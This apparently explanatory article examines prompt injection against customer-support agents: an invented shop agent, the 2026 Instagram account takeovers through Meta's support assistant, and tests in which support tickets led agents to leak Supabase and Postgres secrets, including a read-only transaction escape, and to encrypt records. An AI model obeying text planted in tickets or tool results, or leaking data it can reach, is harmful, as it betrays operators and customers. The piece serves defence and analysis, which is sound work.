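# Prompt injection and data tampering against customer-support agents with backend access

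## How a support agent works and where an attacker can reach it

A customer-support agent is a system built on a language model that answers customers or processes their requests and can call the company's own software. Companies use these agents for order tracking, returns, account changes and refunds. The agent needs credentials for this work, usually for an order database or a CRM (customer relationship management system, the database of customers, contacts, cases and deals), and often for a mailbox or a payment service. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's, so the attacker can use the agent's credentials against the company. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the name in 2022. In 2025 security researchers used the technique to extract sales leads from Salesforce's agent platform, and in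 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant.

The mechanics are easier to follow with an example. Imagine an online shop that sells kitchen goods and runs a support agent with five tools, a tool being an operation in other software that the model can request:

- **Look up an order.** Takes an order number and returns the buyer's name, address, e-mail address and items, plus any note the buyer typed at checkout.
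- **Issue a refund.** Takes an order number and an amount.
- **Change an account's e-mail address.** Takes an account and a new address.
- **Search the help pages.** Looks through the shop's knowledge base, the help pages and documents an agent searches for facts to put in its answers.
- **Save a memory.** Stores a short note about a customer. Agent memory means notes or summaries of this kind, which an agent keeps from one conversation and loads into later ones.

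The shop is invented, but its tools are ordinary. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists account lookups and refunds for lost orders among its first examples.

### One honest refund

Suppose a signed-in customer's kettle arrives with a cracked lid.

1. The customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 came broken and asks for the money back.
2. The shop's software assembles the context, which is everything the model will read: the shop's standing instructions (say, refund broken goods up to $100 within 30 days), descriptions of the five tools, any memories about this customer, and the new message.
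3. The model writes a tool call, a request that ordinary software then carries out. This one consists of the name of the lookup tool and the number 4471. It is only text. "The model can't run your code," as Anthropic tells developers in its own documentation.
4. The shop's software reads the call and queries the order database under the service account, which is the agent's own login to backend systems, usually with wider rights than any single customer has. The database sees the agent's login. It does not see who is typing in the chat window.
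5. The order record comes back as text, and the software adds it to the context. The model runs again on the longer text and calls the help-page search to find the refund rules. It runs a third time and writes a refund call for order 4471 and $38, which the software pays.
6. On its fourth run the model makes no call. It writes a reply to the customer, who gets the money back.

Handling one request about a kettle takes four runs of the model and three tool calls, and each run uses all the text accumulated so far. By the end, that text includes writing from the shop, the customer and whoever wrote the help page. If the kettle was a gift, someone else may have written the checkout note in the order record.

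### Instructions and data in one stream

Labels in the context mark the operator's instructions, the user's messages, and the results of tools. A person reading the transcript could easily tell the shop's refund policy from a note on a parcel.

OpenAI's harmony format, a scheme for laying out conversations, turns the whole exchange, including tool results, into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. In an example for developers, Anthropic has the application send a tool's result back "in a new user message". In the shop, the database's answer would therefore arrive in the same kind of message as the customer's words.

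Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data and the database executes it. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate so that the database never treats data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

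Developers train models to respect the labels. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a ranking in which system messages outrank the developer, the developer outranks the user, and tool results come last. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on simple conflicts between ranks. On an internal test where the user contradicts the developer, its score rose from 0.83 to 0.95, so it still got about one conflict in twenty wrong. Training makes the right behaviour more likely, which is weaker protection than a parameterised query gives.

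Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation for the remaining failures. They took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in each of five role labels, and trained small classifiers to recognise the label from the model's internal states. Then they gave the models text that sounded like a user but was labelled as a tool result. In three of the models, the classifiers put the chance of "user" between 79 and 88 percent, when it should have been near zero if the models went by the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent give away data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the measured confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. The classifiers need access to a model's internals, so this is direct evidence only about models that researchers can inspect in that way, but it fits what David C describes without that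 access.

Prompt injection comes in two forms, and the difference is where the attacker's text enters. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, write the agent's choice of tool call as a function:

*T* = *A*(*I*<sub>sys</sub>, *I*<sub>u</sub>, *H*, *C*)

Here *T* is the tool call, *A* the agent, *I*<sub>sys</sub> the operator's instructions, *I*<sub>u</sub> the user's message, *H* the history of earlier calls and results, and *C* the outside content the agent fetched. The attacker cannot edit *I*<sub>sys</sub> or the agent itself. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and tampers with *I*<sub>u</sub>. In indirect injection, the user is honest and the attacker has tampered with *C*.

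In a harmless example of direct injection, a customer tells the shop's agent that company policy now requires answers in rhyme, and the agent answers in rhyme. In an indirect injection, someone might order a whisk as a present and write in the checkout note that the assistant should wish the reader a happy birthday. When the recipient later asks where the parcel is, the agent looks up the order and opens its reply with birthday wishes that neither the shop nor the recipient asked for. The recipient did nothing unusual, and the person who wrote the note took no part in the conversation.

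### The confused deputy

A support agent that a user manipulates into answering in rhyme embarrasses the company. The same manipulation becomes a security problem because the agent holds a login to backend systems, and the risk of someone tricking a program into misusing its access is much older than language models.

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and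 allowed it, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy had trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when somebody added the licence. Checking the file name would not have helped much, because some users had good reason to send output to that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive one in it. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the user and some from the company, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program like this one, which has legitimate authority and is led by someone without that authority to use it on their behalf.

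The shop's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has to serve every customer, so its service account can open every order, but the person in the chat is entitled to see only their own. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle asks, without any trick wording, about order 4472, which belongs to a stranger. The lookup tool sends the number to the database, the database finds that the agent may read that order, and the agent gives the customer the stranger's address. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an employee simply asks an agent for everyone's salary, and states the condition exactly. Let **R** be the set of allowed pairs of party and resource. The deputy is confused when (user, resource) is not in **R**, (agent, resource) is in **R**, and the agent opens the resource for the user anyway.

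Whether this can happen depends heavily on which login the agent uses. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, a manual for its business software, describes two settings. A "dynamic user" agent, the default, takes on the rights of whoever invoked it. An "AI user" agent has a fixed set of rights, which may exceed the caller's, and can perform actions the caller could not. The first setting is safer, but it assumes that the caller has an account in the system. A shop's customers normally have no login to its order database, so there are no rights for the agent to take on, and a fixed service account is the obvious choice. The shop must then work out who is asking. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* separates public actions, such as explaining a returns policy, from private ones that involve customer data and need a verified user. It leaves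 the company that deploys the agent to set up the verification.

A shop that lets its agent issue refunds still has to decide which refunds to allow. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two decisions that developers tend to merge: which tools an agent has, and whether a particular call, with its amount and recipient, is allowed. The study examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building agents, and of the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three limited the list of tools, but none checked the values in a call against a policy by default before running it. Developers can add that check if they know it is missing.

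Hardy's compiler behaved the same way every time and could be repaired. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences when the deputy is a language model: its decisions are probabilistic and change with the wording of the prompt, its authority comes through a chain of people and programs, and the hostile request can arrive inside a document or an e-mail instead of as an explicit command. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

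### Ways in and kinds of harm

An attacker can reach the shop's agent in at least seven places. The chat window is the most obvious, and probably the one its builders thought about most.

| Entry point | Who can write there | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Anyone who opens the window | At once |
| Support ticket | Any customer, sometimes any visitor | When the agent or an employee takes up the case |
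| Web form | Any visitor, often without an account | When someone asks about the record that the form created |
| E-mail | Anyone who knows the address | On arrival, or in a later search of the mailbox |
| Uploaded document | The customer, or whoever gave the customer the file | While handling the claim |
| Help page | Staff, and anyone whose text finds its way into the knowledge base | Whenever a search returns the page |
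| Memory | The agent, drawing on an earlier conversation | In later conversations |

Mellafe Zuvic adds product descriptions, the results of earlier tool calls and messages from other agents. The attacker in that study "controls content, not code". They don't need a password or a flaw in the shop's software, only a place to enter text that the agent will eventually read.

The harm takes three forms. In a leak, someone gets data they have no right to, as with the stranger's address. Data tampering is an unauthorised change to records, knowledge bases or stored memory, such as adding a false memory that a customer has passed an identity check. An unauthorised action is a call with real-world effects that the operator never approved, such as a refund for a kettle that arrived in perfect order. One call can fall into two categories. Changing the e-mail address on someone's account tampers with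 a record, and if the shop sends password resets to that address, the change also gives the attacker control of the account.

Leaks are hard to define because the agent is supposed to see the data. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, point out that access to information does not include permission to send it anywhere. For example, a postal address belongs in a delivery request but may not belong in a product-support query. They also note that data can leak through the values in a tool call, which many interfaces never display, so the customer may see a normal reply.

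### What a leak needs

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, listed three conditions for a leak: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. The third condition is the exit channel, the route by which leaked data reaches the attacker. Exit channels are easy to overlook because an agent can leak data not only by sending an e-mail but also by loading an image from a web address that contains the data, or by showing a link for someone to click. According to Willison, vendors usually fixed the leaks that researchers reported by closing the exit channel, which left the model just as likely to follow injected instructions. Willison was still recording new leaks of the same kind in July 2026.

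The shop's agent meets all three conditions in its normal work because it reads messages from strangers, can open every order, and sends replies. When the attacker is the person in the chat, they receive the data in the agent's reply. The shop can hardly block replies, so it can only limit which orders the agent can open for that person. In an indirect injection, the reply goes to an honest customer, so the attacker needs another route, such as an image or an outgoing e-mail, and blocking those routes helps.

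An attacker doesn't need the third condition to tamper with data or trigger unauthorised actions. An agent that takes in untrusted text and can issue refunds is already exposed, because the attacker wants the money and doesn't need to get any data out. Even if the shop blocked every image, link and outgoing message, the agent could still refund the undamaged kettle.

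## The 2026 Instagram account takeovers through Meta's support assistant

Between 17 April and 31 May 2026, attackers took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support tool to send password reset links to their own e-mail addresses. They didn't need to extract data through the chat, because this unauthorised action let them enter the accounts and read whatever was there.

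The best evidence comes from Meta's lawyers, who wrote to several state attorneys general on 5 June. The press began covering the story on 1 June, but reporters had to rely largely on videos and messages the attackers posted on Telegram, and the early articles disagree on some important points.

### What the tool was for

Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) describes an early test on Facebook of an AI support assistant meant to help people recover accounts and change settings. Meta rolled the assistant out on both Facebook and Instagram on 19 March 2026. It promised users that the assistant would take actions, including password resets, as well as answer questions (Meta, 2026). Meta offered these actions on Facebook first and planned to add them to Instagram. It had also begun offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in to either service,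 starting with selected cases in the US and Canada.

Customers who can't log in are the hardest to serve safely. The customer with the broken kettle had signed in, so the shop knew who was asking. When someone is locked out of Instagram, Meta has to decide from other evidence whether that person owns the account. Being too strict also hurts real account owners. According to the blog Cybersecguru, quoted in Krebs on Security (2026), recovering a locked account could take weeks of back-and-forth with an automated ticketing system.

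Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the tool "High Touch Support" and describes it as an AI-assisted system for people locked out of Instagram. Reporters call it the Meta AI support assistant. The letter does not connect the two names, but they almost certainly refer to the same tool.

### Where the reset links went

According to Meta, a locked-out user could ask the tool to e-mail a reset link. Meta's software should have refused if the address the user gave differed from the one on the account, but because of a bug it sent the link anyway. Whoever received the link could choose a new password. They could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a code from the owner's phone or an authenticator app as well as the password.

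In one of the attackers' videos, described by Krebs on Security, the attacker used a VPN to make the connection appear to come from near the target's home town. The attacker then asked the assistant to link a new e-mail address to the account, and the assistant sent a one-time code to that address. According to a news report quoted in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026), the attacker then gave the code to the assistant, which displayed a button for resetting the password.

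The code confirms only that the person in the chat can read mail at the address they have just supplied, so an attacker can pass the check as easily as the owner can. The blogger astral100 called this a "self-referential loop" in *The Deputy Did What It Was Told*.

The attackers' reason for needing the VPN is less certain. MacRumors (2026) concluded that Meta appeared to be using location to verify ownership, and pointed to Meta's earlier remark that its systems recognised "familiar locations better than ever". According to the report that Schneier quoted, the attackers wanted to avoid triggering Instagram's automated protections. Meta did not mention location in its letter. The second explanation seems more likely, since Meta had announced in March that another of its AI systems had stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile.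 An attacker who uses a VPN to appear to be in the owner's town avoids the first of those warning signs.

MacRumors also reported that Meta asked for a selfie in some cases and that attackers used AI to get past this check. Meta had introduced an optional selfie video for account recovery in December, so the claim is plausible, but Meta's letter contains nothing about it.

### How many accounts, and whose

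In the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta reported that a total of 20,225 people were affected, including 30 Maine residents. According to the Nebraska letter, 37 of those affected live in Nebraska.

Meta counted users without two-factor authentication whose password someone had reset through the tool and whose account an unauthorised party had probably entered. The company calls its count an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the resets. One of the first reports of the Maine filing, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI*, gave the number as "at least 20,225", which wrongly presents Meta's upper bound as a lower bound. The true number could still be higher than Meta's count if its records missed any takeovers.

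It is also unclear which countries the total covers. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) describes all the affected users as American, but the Maine listing gives a total without naming a country. A rough calculation suggests that many lived elsewhere. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million residents and 67 affected users, and the same rate across the United States would produce fewer than 7,000. However, two small states are a poor sample, and attackers looking for famous or valuable accounts may have found more of them in California or New York.

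Meta said an intruder who took over an account could have reached direct messages, phone numbers, dates of birth and connected accounts, among other things. The company told Nebraska that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had accessed.

Press reports named four well-known victims: the dormant Instagram account of the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora, US Space Force chief master sergeant John Bentivegna, and Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta. The evidence linking them to the support tool varies. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first press report, said only that the hackers' claims "coincide with" the takeovers of prominent accounts. Meta confirmed that the Obama account was hacked but disputed that the hackers used the support tool, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI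 chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. A connection is likely but unproven, because Krebs on Security found that the Telegram account that posted the attack video also linked to screenshots of the defaced accounts, covered in pro-Iranian images.

Many of the attackers were probably after money. Short usernames from Instagram's early days, such as common first names, sell as collectibles. The people behind the video claimed to have taken several with a total resale value of more than half a million dollars.

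Some users had more trouble than others recovering their accounts. Wong told Reuters, in a report republished by Inside Retail, that she got her account back in five to ten minutes. Another user, quoted in CPO Magazine, spent six hours looking for a human and received four broken links from Meta's support AI.

### Two-factor authentication

Reports conflict on whether the attackers got past two-factor authentication. Tangermann wrote in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (2026) that changing the e-mail address allowed the attackers to complete two-factor authentication. Meta told the attorneys general that the attackers could log in only to accounts whose owners had not enabled it.

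The attackers who released the video also said that their method failed against every account with multi-factor authentication, as Krebs on Security reported on 1 June, four days before Meta's letter. Meta has an interest in playing the incident down, and people who sell stolen accounts have an interest in boasting, so their agreement makes the claim considerably more credible.

The one-time code sent by e-mail may explain the confusion, because it looked like a second factor but was part of the recovery process. After resetting the password on an account with two-factor authentication, an attacker would still need the code from the owner's phone or authenticator app to log in.

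Meta's total of 20,225 can't independently settle the question, because the company excluded every account with two-factor authentication from the count. The attackers may also have reset passwords on accounts they then couldn't get into, and the total doesn't include the owners of those accounts.

### How long the method circulated

The sources give three starting dates. MacRumors traced the method to March, the month of the rollout, based on 404 Media's reporting. The Maine listing dates the breach to 17 April. Krebs on Security reported that word of the method was spreading across several Telegram channels on 31 May.

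These dates are compatible if they mark different events. A small group could have known the method in March and kept it quiet, since a secret way to steal usernames is more valuable than a public one. The Maine date would then mark the first takeover that Meta could identify in its records, and 31 May the day the method became widely known. The March date has the weakest evidence of the three because it rests on Telegram messages that 404 Media reviewed.

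The 20,225 takeovers average about 450 a day over the 45 days from 17 April to 31 May. The daily numbers were probably very uneven, because MacRumors reported that takeovers increased once the method became public. Meta discovered the problem on the day the instructions spread, so the publicity may well have alerted the company before its own monitoring did.

The end date is also disputed. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said on Monday 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. On Tuesday, more users reported losing their accounts and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch. Meta later wrote that it had switched off the tool on 31 May and cancelled all the reset links generated through the faulty route. If so, some of Tuesday's reports may have come from owners who mistook a lockout for a theft. Meta had put every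 potentially affected account behind a compulsory security check, which would have locked some owners out. Anyone selling the method would also have had an incentive to claim that it still worked.

### Was it prompt injection?

Commentators disagreed about whether this was a prompt injection, and the answer affects what other companies should fix. The Decoder called it one, on the grounds that a language model can't reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious instruction. Willison (2026) wrote that this case "hardly even qualifies" and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a system that let it skip through the entire recovery process. In the Reuters report, Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift similarly said that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

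Even a model completely immune to prompt injection, which always followed its operator's instructions whatever users said, would not have stopped an attacker from taking over an account through Meta's tool. The attacker would claim to be locked out and supply an e-mail address. Meta wants the tool to help locked-out users, so the model would be following its instructions when it passed the request on. The software would then send the link to the attacker because it failed to compare the supplied address with the one on the account.

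The request that 404 Media published from one of the videos was much like one that an honest user might send after changing e-mail providers. The attacker did not invent a policy, pretend to be from Meta or try to cancel earlier instructions.

If the comparison were repaired instead and the model were still easy to manipulate, the takeover would fail. The attacker could get the model to accept any claim, but the software would not send a link to an address that didn't match.

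Willison is right on the facts in Meta's letter, but Meta has not released the instructions it gave the model. If Meta instructed the model to accept only the address on file, and the attackers got it to disregard that instruction, the attack would count as direct injection. A model immune to injection might then have prevented it, if it could see the address on file. This scenario seems unlikely, because Meta wrote that "the system" should have rejected the request, and it traced the failure to ordinary code.

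Meta also wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". This may well be true of the language model, but it is hard to accept for the product as a whole, because a recovery tool that sends reset links to strangers isn't working properly for the people who lose their accounts. The same letter opened by describing a vulnerability in "an Instagram account recovery support tool", and Meta disabled that tool to take the faulty code out of service.

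Others, including astral100, described the tool as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* makes this case at length. The label fits the outcome, since the tool could reset passwords for accounts the attackers had no right to, but it fits the cause less well. In Hardy's story, the operating system had correctly identified who was running the compiler. Meta's tool never established who was in the chat, so it had no correct identity to confuse with its own.

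That difference affects the fix. Stack Overflow sketches a function that adds a recovery address to an account, and proposes that the function also take the caller's identity from their login session and refuse anyone who isn't the owner. This works for a signed-in customer, but a locked-out customer has no login session, so proof of ownership has to come from something Meta knew before the lockout. The Decoder suggested a confirmation sent to the original e-mail address, or a notification on a device the owner had already verified.

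Several writers thought that a person in the same job would have stopped the attack. Stack Overflow gives the example of a support worker who sees a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery e-mail, suspects something is wrong and refuses. Such a worker might have saved the Obama White House account, but the argument is less convincing for thousands of ordinary accounts, where a request to use a new address looks routine. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, pointed out to Krebs on Security that attackers also fool human support staff.

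The security writer Bruce Schneier expected Meta to block this tactic but argued that there are many others, that nobody can block them "as a class", and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for account recovery. He published this on 4 June, a day before Meta disclosed that the address comparison was missing. His argument is strong for any decision left to the model's judgement. It is weaker when ordinary code compares the addresses, because the code does not process the attacker's arguments and so blocks the request however it is worded.

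### What Meta changed

Meta reported that it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding links on the day it discovered the attack. It then required a security check to enter potentially affected accounts and told affected users to reset their passwords. The Maine listing gives 19 June as the date for notifying users and records that Meta offered no identity theft protection.

Meta promised that before relaunching the tool, it would make the software check the e-mail address against existing account information ahead of any password reset. It gave no date for a relaunch. In the attackers' videos, the assistant appeared to link the new address to the account first, while Meta's letter mentions only a link sent to an address not connected to the account. If the assistant could add an address, a check run afterwards would find the attacker's address on file and approve it. The check therefore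 has to use addresses that were on file before the conversation began, and the assistant must not be able to add any at an unverified user's request.

A strict check also shuts out people who have lost access to their old mailbox as well as their Instagram password. Cybersecguru believed that Meta had built the assistant partly to relink lost e-mail addresses. Those users will need another proof of identity, such as a device they have used before or the selfie video, which attackers had reportedly already bypassed.

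Meta also told the attorneys general that it was reviewing similar account recovery processes across its platforms. The review as described doesn't cover agents that do other work. According to Stack Overflow, Meta launched a Business Agent the same week it disabled the recovery tool, and that agent takes payments and connects to outside systems such as Shopify and Zendesk.

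## Support tickets that made an agent leak its database

The attackers who took over Instagram accounts talked to Meta's assistant directly. An attacker can also write instructions in a support ticket and wait for an agent to read them. Three groups of researchers demonstrated this in tests in 2025 and 2026. In each test, the attacker used only the ticket, and the private data appeared in that same ticket.

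### The Supabase test

Supabase hosts app developers' databases on Postgres, a widely used open-source program. In 2025 the security firm General Analysis set up a support desk on Supabase and connected the desk's database to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to data and tools. A small program called an MCP server, or connector, lets the model perform operations such as running a database query.

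*When AI Has Root*, a post by Pomerium, which sells access controls, lists what each party could do. Customers could open a ticket and add messages to it. Support staff could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. The developer's assistant could run any query on any table.

The attacker filed a ticket containing instructions for the assistant. Nothing happened until a developer asked Cursor to show the latest tickets. The assistant fetched the messages, treated the attacker's text as a request and ran two queries. The first read a private table of integration tokens, which are credentials for connecting to other services. The second added the tokens to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker could read by reloading the page.

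Cursor is a programming tool, not a customer-support agent. The leak happened because a developer viewed customers' messages through a login with far more access than the support login. A support worker who opened the same ticket could not have leaked the tokens, even with an assistant equally vulnerable to prompt injection, because the support login had no access to them.

### Row-level security and the key that skips it

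Row-level security is a database rule that limits which rows of a table a login may see or change. If the kitchen shop used it, a policy on the orders table could restrict signed-in customers to rows with their own account number. The customer with the broken kettle could then ask for every order and get back only their own. The database applies the policy itself, so clever wording in the chat doesn't give the customer access to other people's orders.

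However, the policy covers only some logins. According to Supabase's *API keys*, each key corresponds to a Postgres role, which is a login with a set of rights. Developers can safely put a "publishable" key in a web page because row-level security applies to its roles. The "service_role" key belongs to a role that bypasses every policy. Supabase intends it for servers and office tools that run their own checks on what each caller may do.

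Cursor's connector used the service_role key, and the assistant made no such checks. Supabase plans to retire this key by the end of 2026, but the "secret keys" that replace it use the same role and skip the same policies.

General Analysis wrote that the assistant's role "bypasses all row-level security (RLS) protections" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) denied that MCP bypasses these protections, which it said "remain fully enforced", but conceded that the connector had run with higher privileges in this case. Both accounts fit the documentation, because Postgres enforced its rules and those rules exempt the assistant's role. Stricter policies would therefore not have prevented the leak, but a login with fewer rights would have.

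### What Supabase changed

Willison wrote about the test on 6 July 2025. A Supabase engineer replied on the forum Hacker News that the company had added protections a few weeks earlier. Its documentation now encouraged a read-only mode, and the connector wrapped query results in text discouraging the model from following instructions inside them. The engineer said the published attacks stopped working after these changes, even against weaker models, and complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages.

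The wrapping makes a model less likely to obey a ticket, but it is only more text for the model to read. In September, under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong", Supabase acknowledged that such measures had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. The company's main advice was never to connect an AI agent to production data, the live data of real customers. It also admitted that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database.

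Supabase also urged developers to keep manual approval on, so that Cursor runs each tool call only after they approve it. A developer who had asked for a list of tickets might question a query that reads a table of credentials. But people who approve dozens of harmless queries a day stop reading them, a risk Supabase also warned about.

Read-only mode is a firmer protection because, as Willison pointed out, it would have stopped the assistant from copying the tokens into the ticket. He still saw an "enormous risk" in giving an agent read access. The tokens could still end up in the developer's chat, and a second connector that can send e-mail or post messages would give the attacker another way to get them out. Supabase recommends read-only mode in its current documentation but leaves it optional. When a developer turns it on, the connector runs queries as a Postgres user that can't change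 anything.

Supabase said in September 2025 that it knew of no customer who had lost data this way. Later accounts can give a different impression. For example, *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, lists the test under "Supabase Incident".

### The "read-only" connector that could write

The security company TrendAI ran a similar test with a different connector that was already supposed to be read-only. Its *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a simulated software company with a triage agent, which reads incoming tickets and posts replies where customers can see them. The same database held a table of login tokens and API keys (passwords for programs) that the agent's service account could read but customers could not.

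The agent reached the database through a Postgres connector built from code that Anthropic had published as a reference example. The connector was meant to let a model read anything in the database without changing it, and it relied on transactions, a standard database feature, to do this.

A transaction is a group of operations that take effect together or not at all. When a bank moves $50 between two accounts, it puts the subtraction and the addition in one transaction, so a crash halfway through can't lose the $50. The program opens the transaction, runs its operations, and either commits them, which makes them permanent, or rolls them back. A program can also declare a transaction read-only, and Postgres then refuses any change until the transaction ends.

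The connector opened a read-only transaction for every query, ran whatever the model had written, and rolled the transaction back. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) shows Postgres refusing a single command to delete all the tables under this setup. But the connector accepted several commands in one query, and if one of them ended the transaction, Postgres ran the rest outside the read-only restriction and with the login's full rights.

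In TrendAI's test, the attacker's ticket looked like a note about internal procedure. The agent made two tool calls. The first read every secret in the tokens table, and the second escaped from the read-only transaction and copied the secrets into a comment on the ticket. An agent with write access can also damage the database, and TrendAI used another ticket to encrypt customer records.

The second call worked only because the agent's login had permission to write. The company had relied on the connector to prevent writes. Datadog recommended a login with restricted rights, which would have made Postgres refuse the comment even after the transaction had ended. A smaller problem would have remained, because the connector reused database connections and an attacker could change a connection's settings to disrupt other people's queries. Datadog's patch allows one command per call and discards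 the connection afterwards.

The agent in TrendAI's set-up had to post replies, which a truly read-only connector would not allow. A real company would have to give the agent another way to reply, such as a separate tool for comments. An attacker could then try to get the tokens into an ordinary reply without using the flaw. A working read-only mode therefore protects a support agent less than it protects a developer's assistant, because the support agent has to write to customers. The company would also have to stop the agent from reading the tokens.

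### How an old flaw became reachable

TrendAI's researchers found the flaw by asking Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, whether the connector was secure. The assistant's first answer was that the connector allowed only reads. When the researchers asked whether it was sure, it examined the source code and found the way around the read-only restriction within seconds.

By then the flaw was public and more than a year old. Datadog Security Labs and TrendAI give these dates:

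| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | The connector's first version comes out with the flaw in it |
| 27 November 2024 | A security researcher reports the flaw privately |
| 1 April 2025 | A Datadog engineer independently reports it and supplies a patch |
| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic fixes the source code and archives the project, but the packages that people download keep the flaw |
| 10 July 2025 | Deprecation: the connector is officially obsolete |
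| 21 August 2025 | Datadog discloses the flaw publicly |
| 28 January 2026 | TrendAI reports the copy on Docker Hub, a site for ready-to-run software |
| 30 January 2026 | Docker confirms the flaw and plans to remove the copy, which it later does |

The Docker copy had more than 100,000 downloads, but that figure doesn't show how many companies used it, since one company can download it many times. In August 2025 Datadog counted about 1,000 downloads a week. If that rate held, people downloaded the flawed copy about 23,000 times between the disclosure and Docker's confirmation. A second copy on npm, a library of JavaScript packages, had about 21,000 downloads a week, and TrendAI's report to Docker did not cover it. Removing a package from a download site also doesn't protect companies that already run it.

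TrendAI argues that nobody could have exploited the flaw before AI agents, because the application's queries were fixed and no employee would type the necessary commands by accident. This is true of ordinary business software, but the connector was built to let AI models query databases, so it had no use before AI. Datadog had already described how someone chatting with an agent could use the flaw to delete every table.

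It matters more whose text decides the query. A developer using an assistant to query their own database gains little by escaping read-only mode, because they can usually change the database anyway. Customers have no such access, and ordinary support software only stores their tickets as text. But when an agent reads those tickets and writes its own queries, a ticket can describe a query and the agent may send it.

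Other connectors have had similar problems. In September 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-59333* (2025) reported that ExecuteAutomation's connector also failed to enforce its read-only mode. In a security bulletin on a Postgres connector, AWS (2026) called a login with minimal rights "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit whatever query arrives. AWS specifically warned against administrator logins, which skip row-level security as Supabase's service_role does.

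### Entrance and exit in the same ticket

Most indirect injections need a separate channel for getting data out, but a support ticket already provides one because customers must be able to write in it and read the answers.

The ticket supplies two of Willison's three conditions for a leak, untrusted content and a way out, and the agent's login supplies the third, access to private data. Willison noted that most such attacks on MCP users depend on combining several connectors, while Supabase's could provide all three conditions alone. Blocking images and outgoing e-mail would not have helped in either test, because the agent copied the secrets from one table to another within the same database and the company's support page then displayed them to the attacker.

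The tests were easier than a real attack in one respect, because the researchers had built the databases and knew there was a table of tokens to ask for. An outsider would have to guess, although an agent can often help. Supabase's connector, for example, includes a tool that lists the tables. The two demonstrations also don't show how often such an attack would work, since each describes a successful run.

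In the third test, which involved no database queries, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (*Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, June 2025) attacked Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. They work for Cato Networks, which sells controls on companies' use of AI tools. Atlassian had released its own MCP connector the month before. The attacker filed a ticket through the customer portal, and a support engineer later used Claude to process it. Claude followed the instructions in the ticket, collected internal data that the attacker had no right to see, and wrote it into the ticket.

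Cato's test suggests that an agent is not necessarily safe just because it has only the rights of the person using it. Atlassian's connector used the engineer's permissions rather than an all-powerful service account, but the agent obeyed text written by the attacker. Waizel and colleagues describe the engineer as a proxy for the attacker. To prevent this, whenever the agent reads a ticket from outside, its rights would have to be limited to what the ticket's author may see.

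Waizel and colleagues also found many companies' service portals through an ordinary web search. This shows that outsiders can easily reach such portals, but not that the companies had connected an agent or were vulnerable.

Atlassian has since published a general warning to customers that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions", without mentioning Cato. It recommends giving agents as little access as possible and requiring a person's approval before any action that changes data. In Cato's test, the approval step would have paused the agent before it wrote the internal data into the ticket. The engineer would then have had to notice that the proposed reply contained information the customer should not see.

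## Support tickets and documents that made an agent alter records

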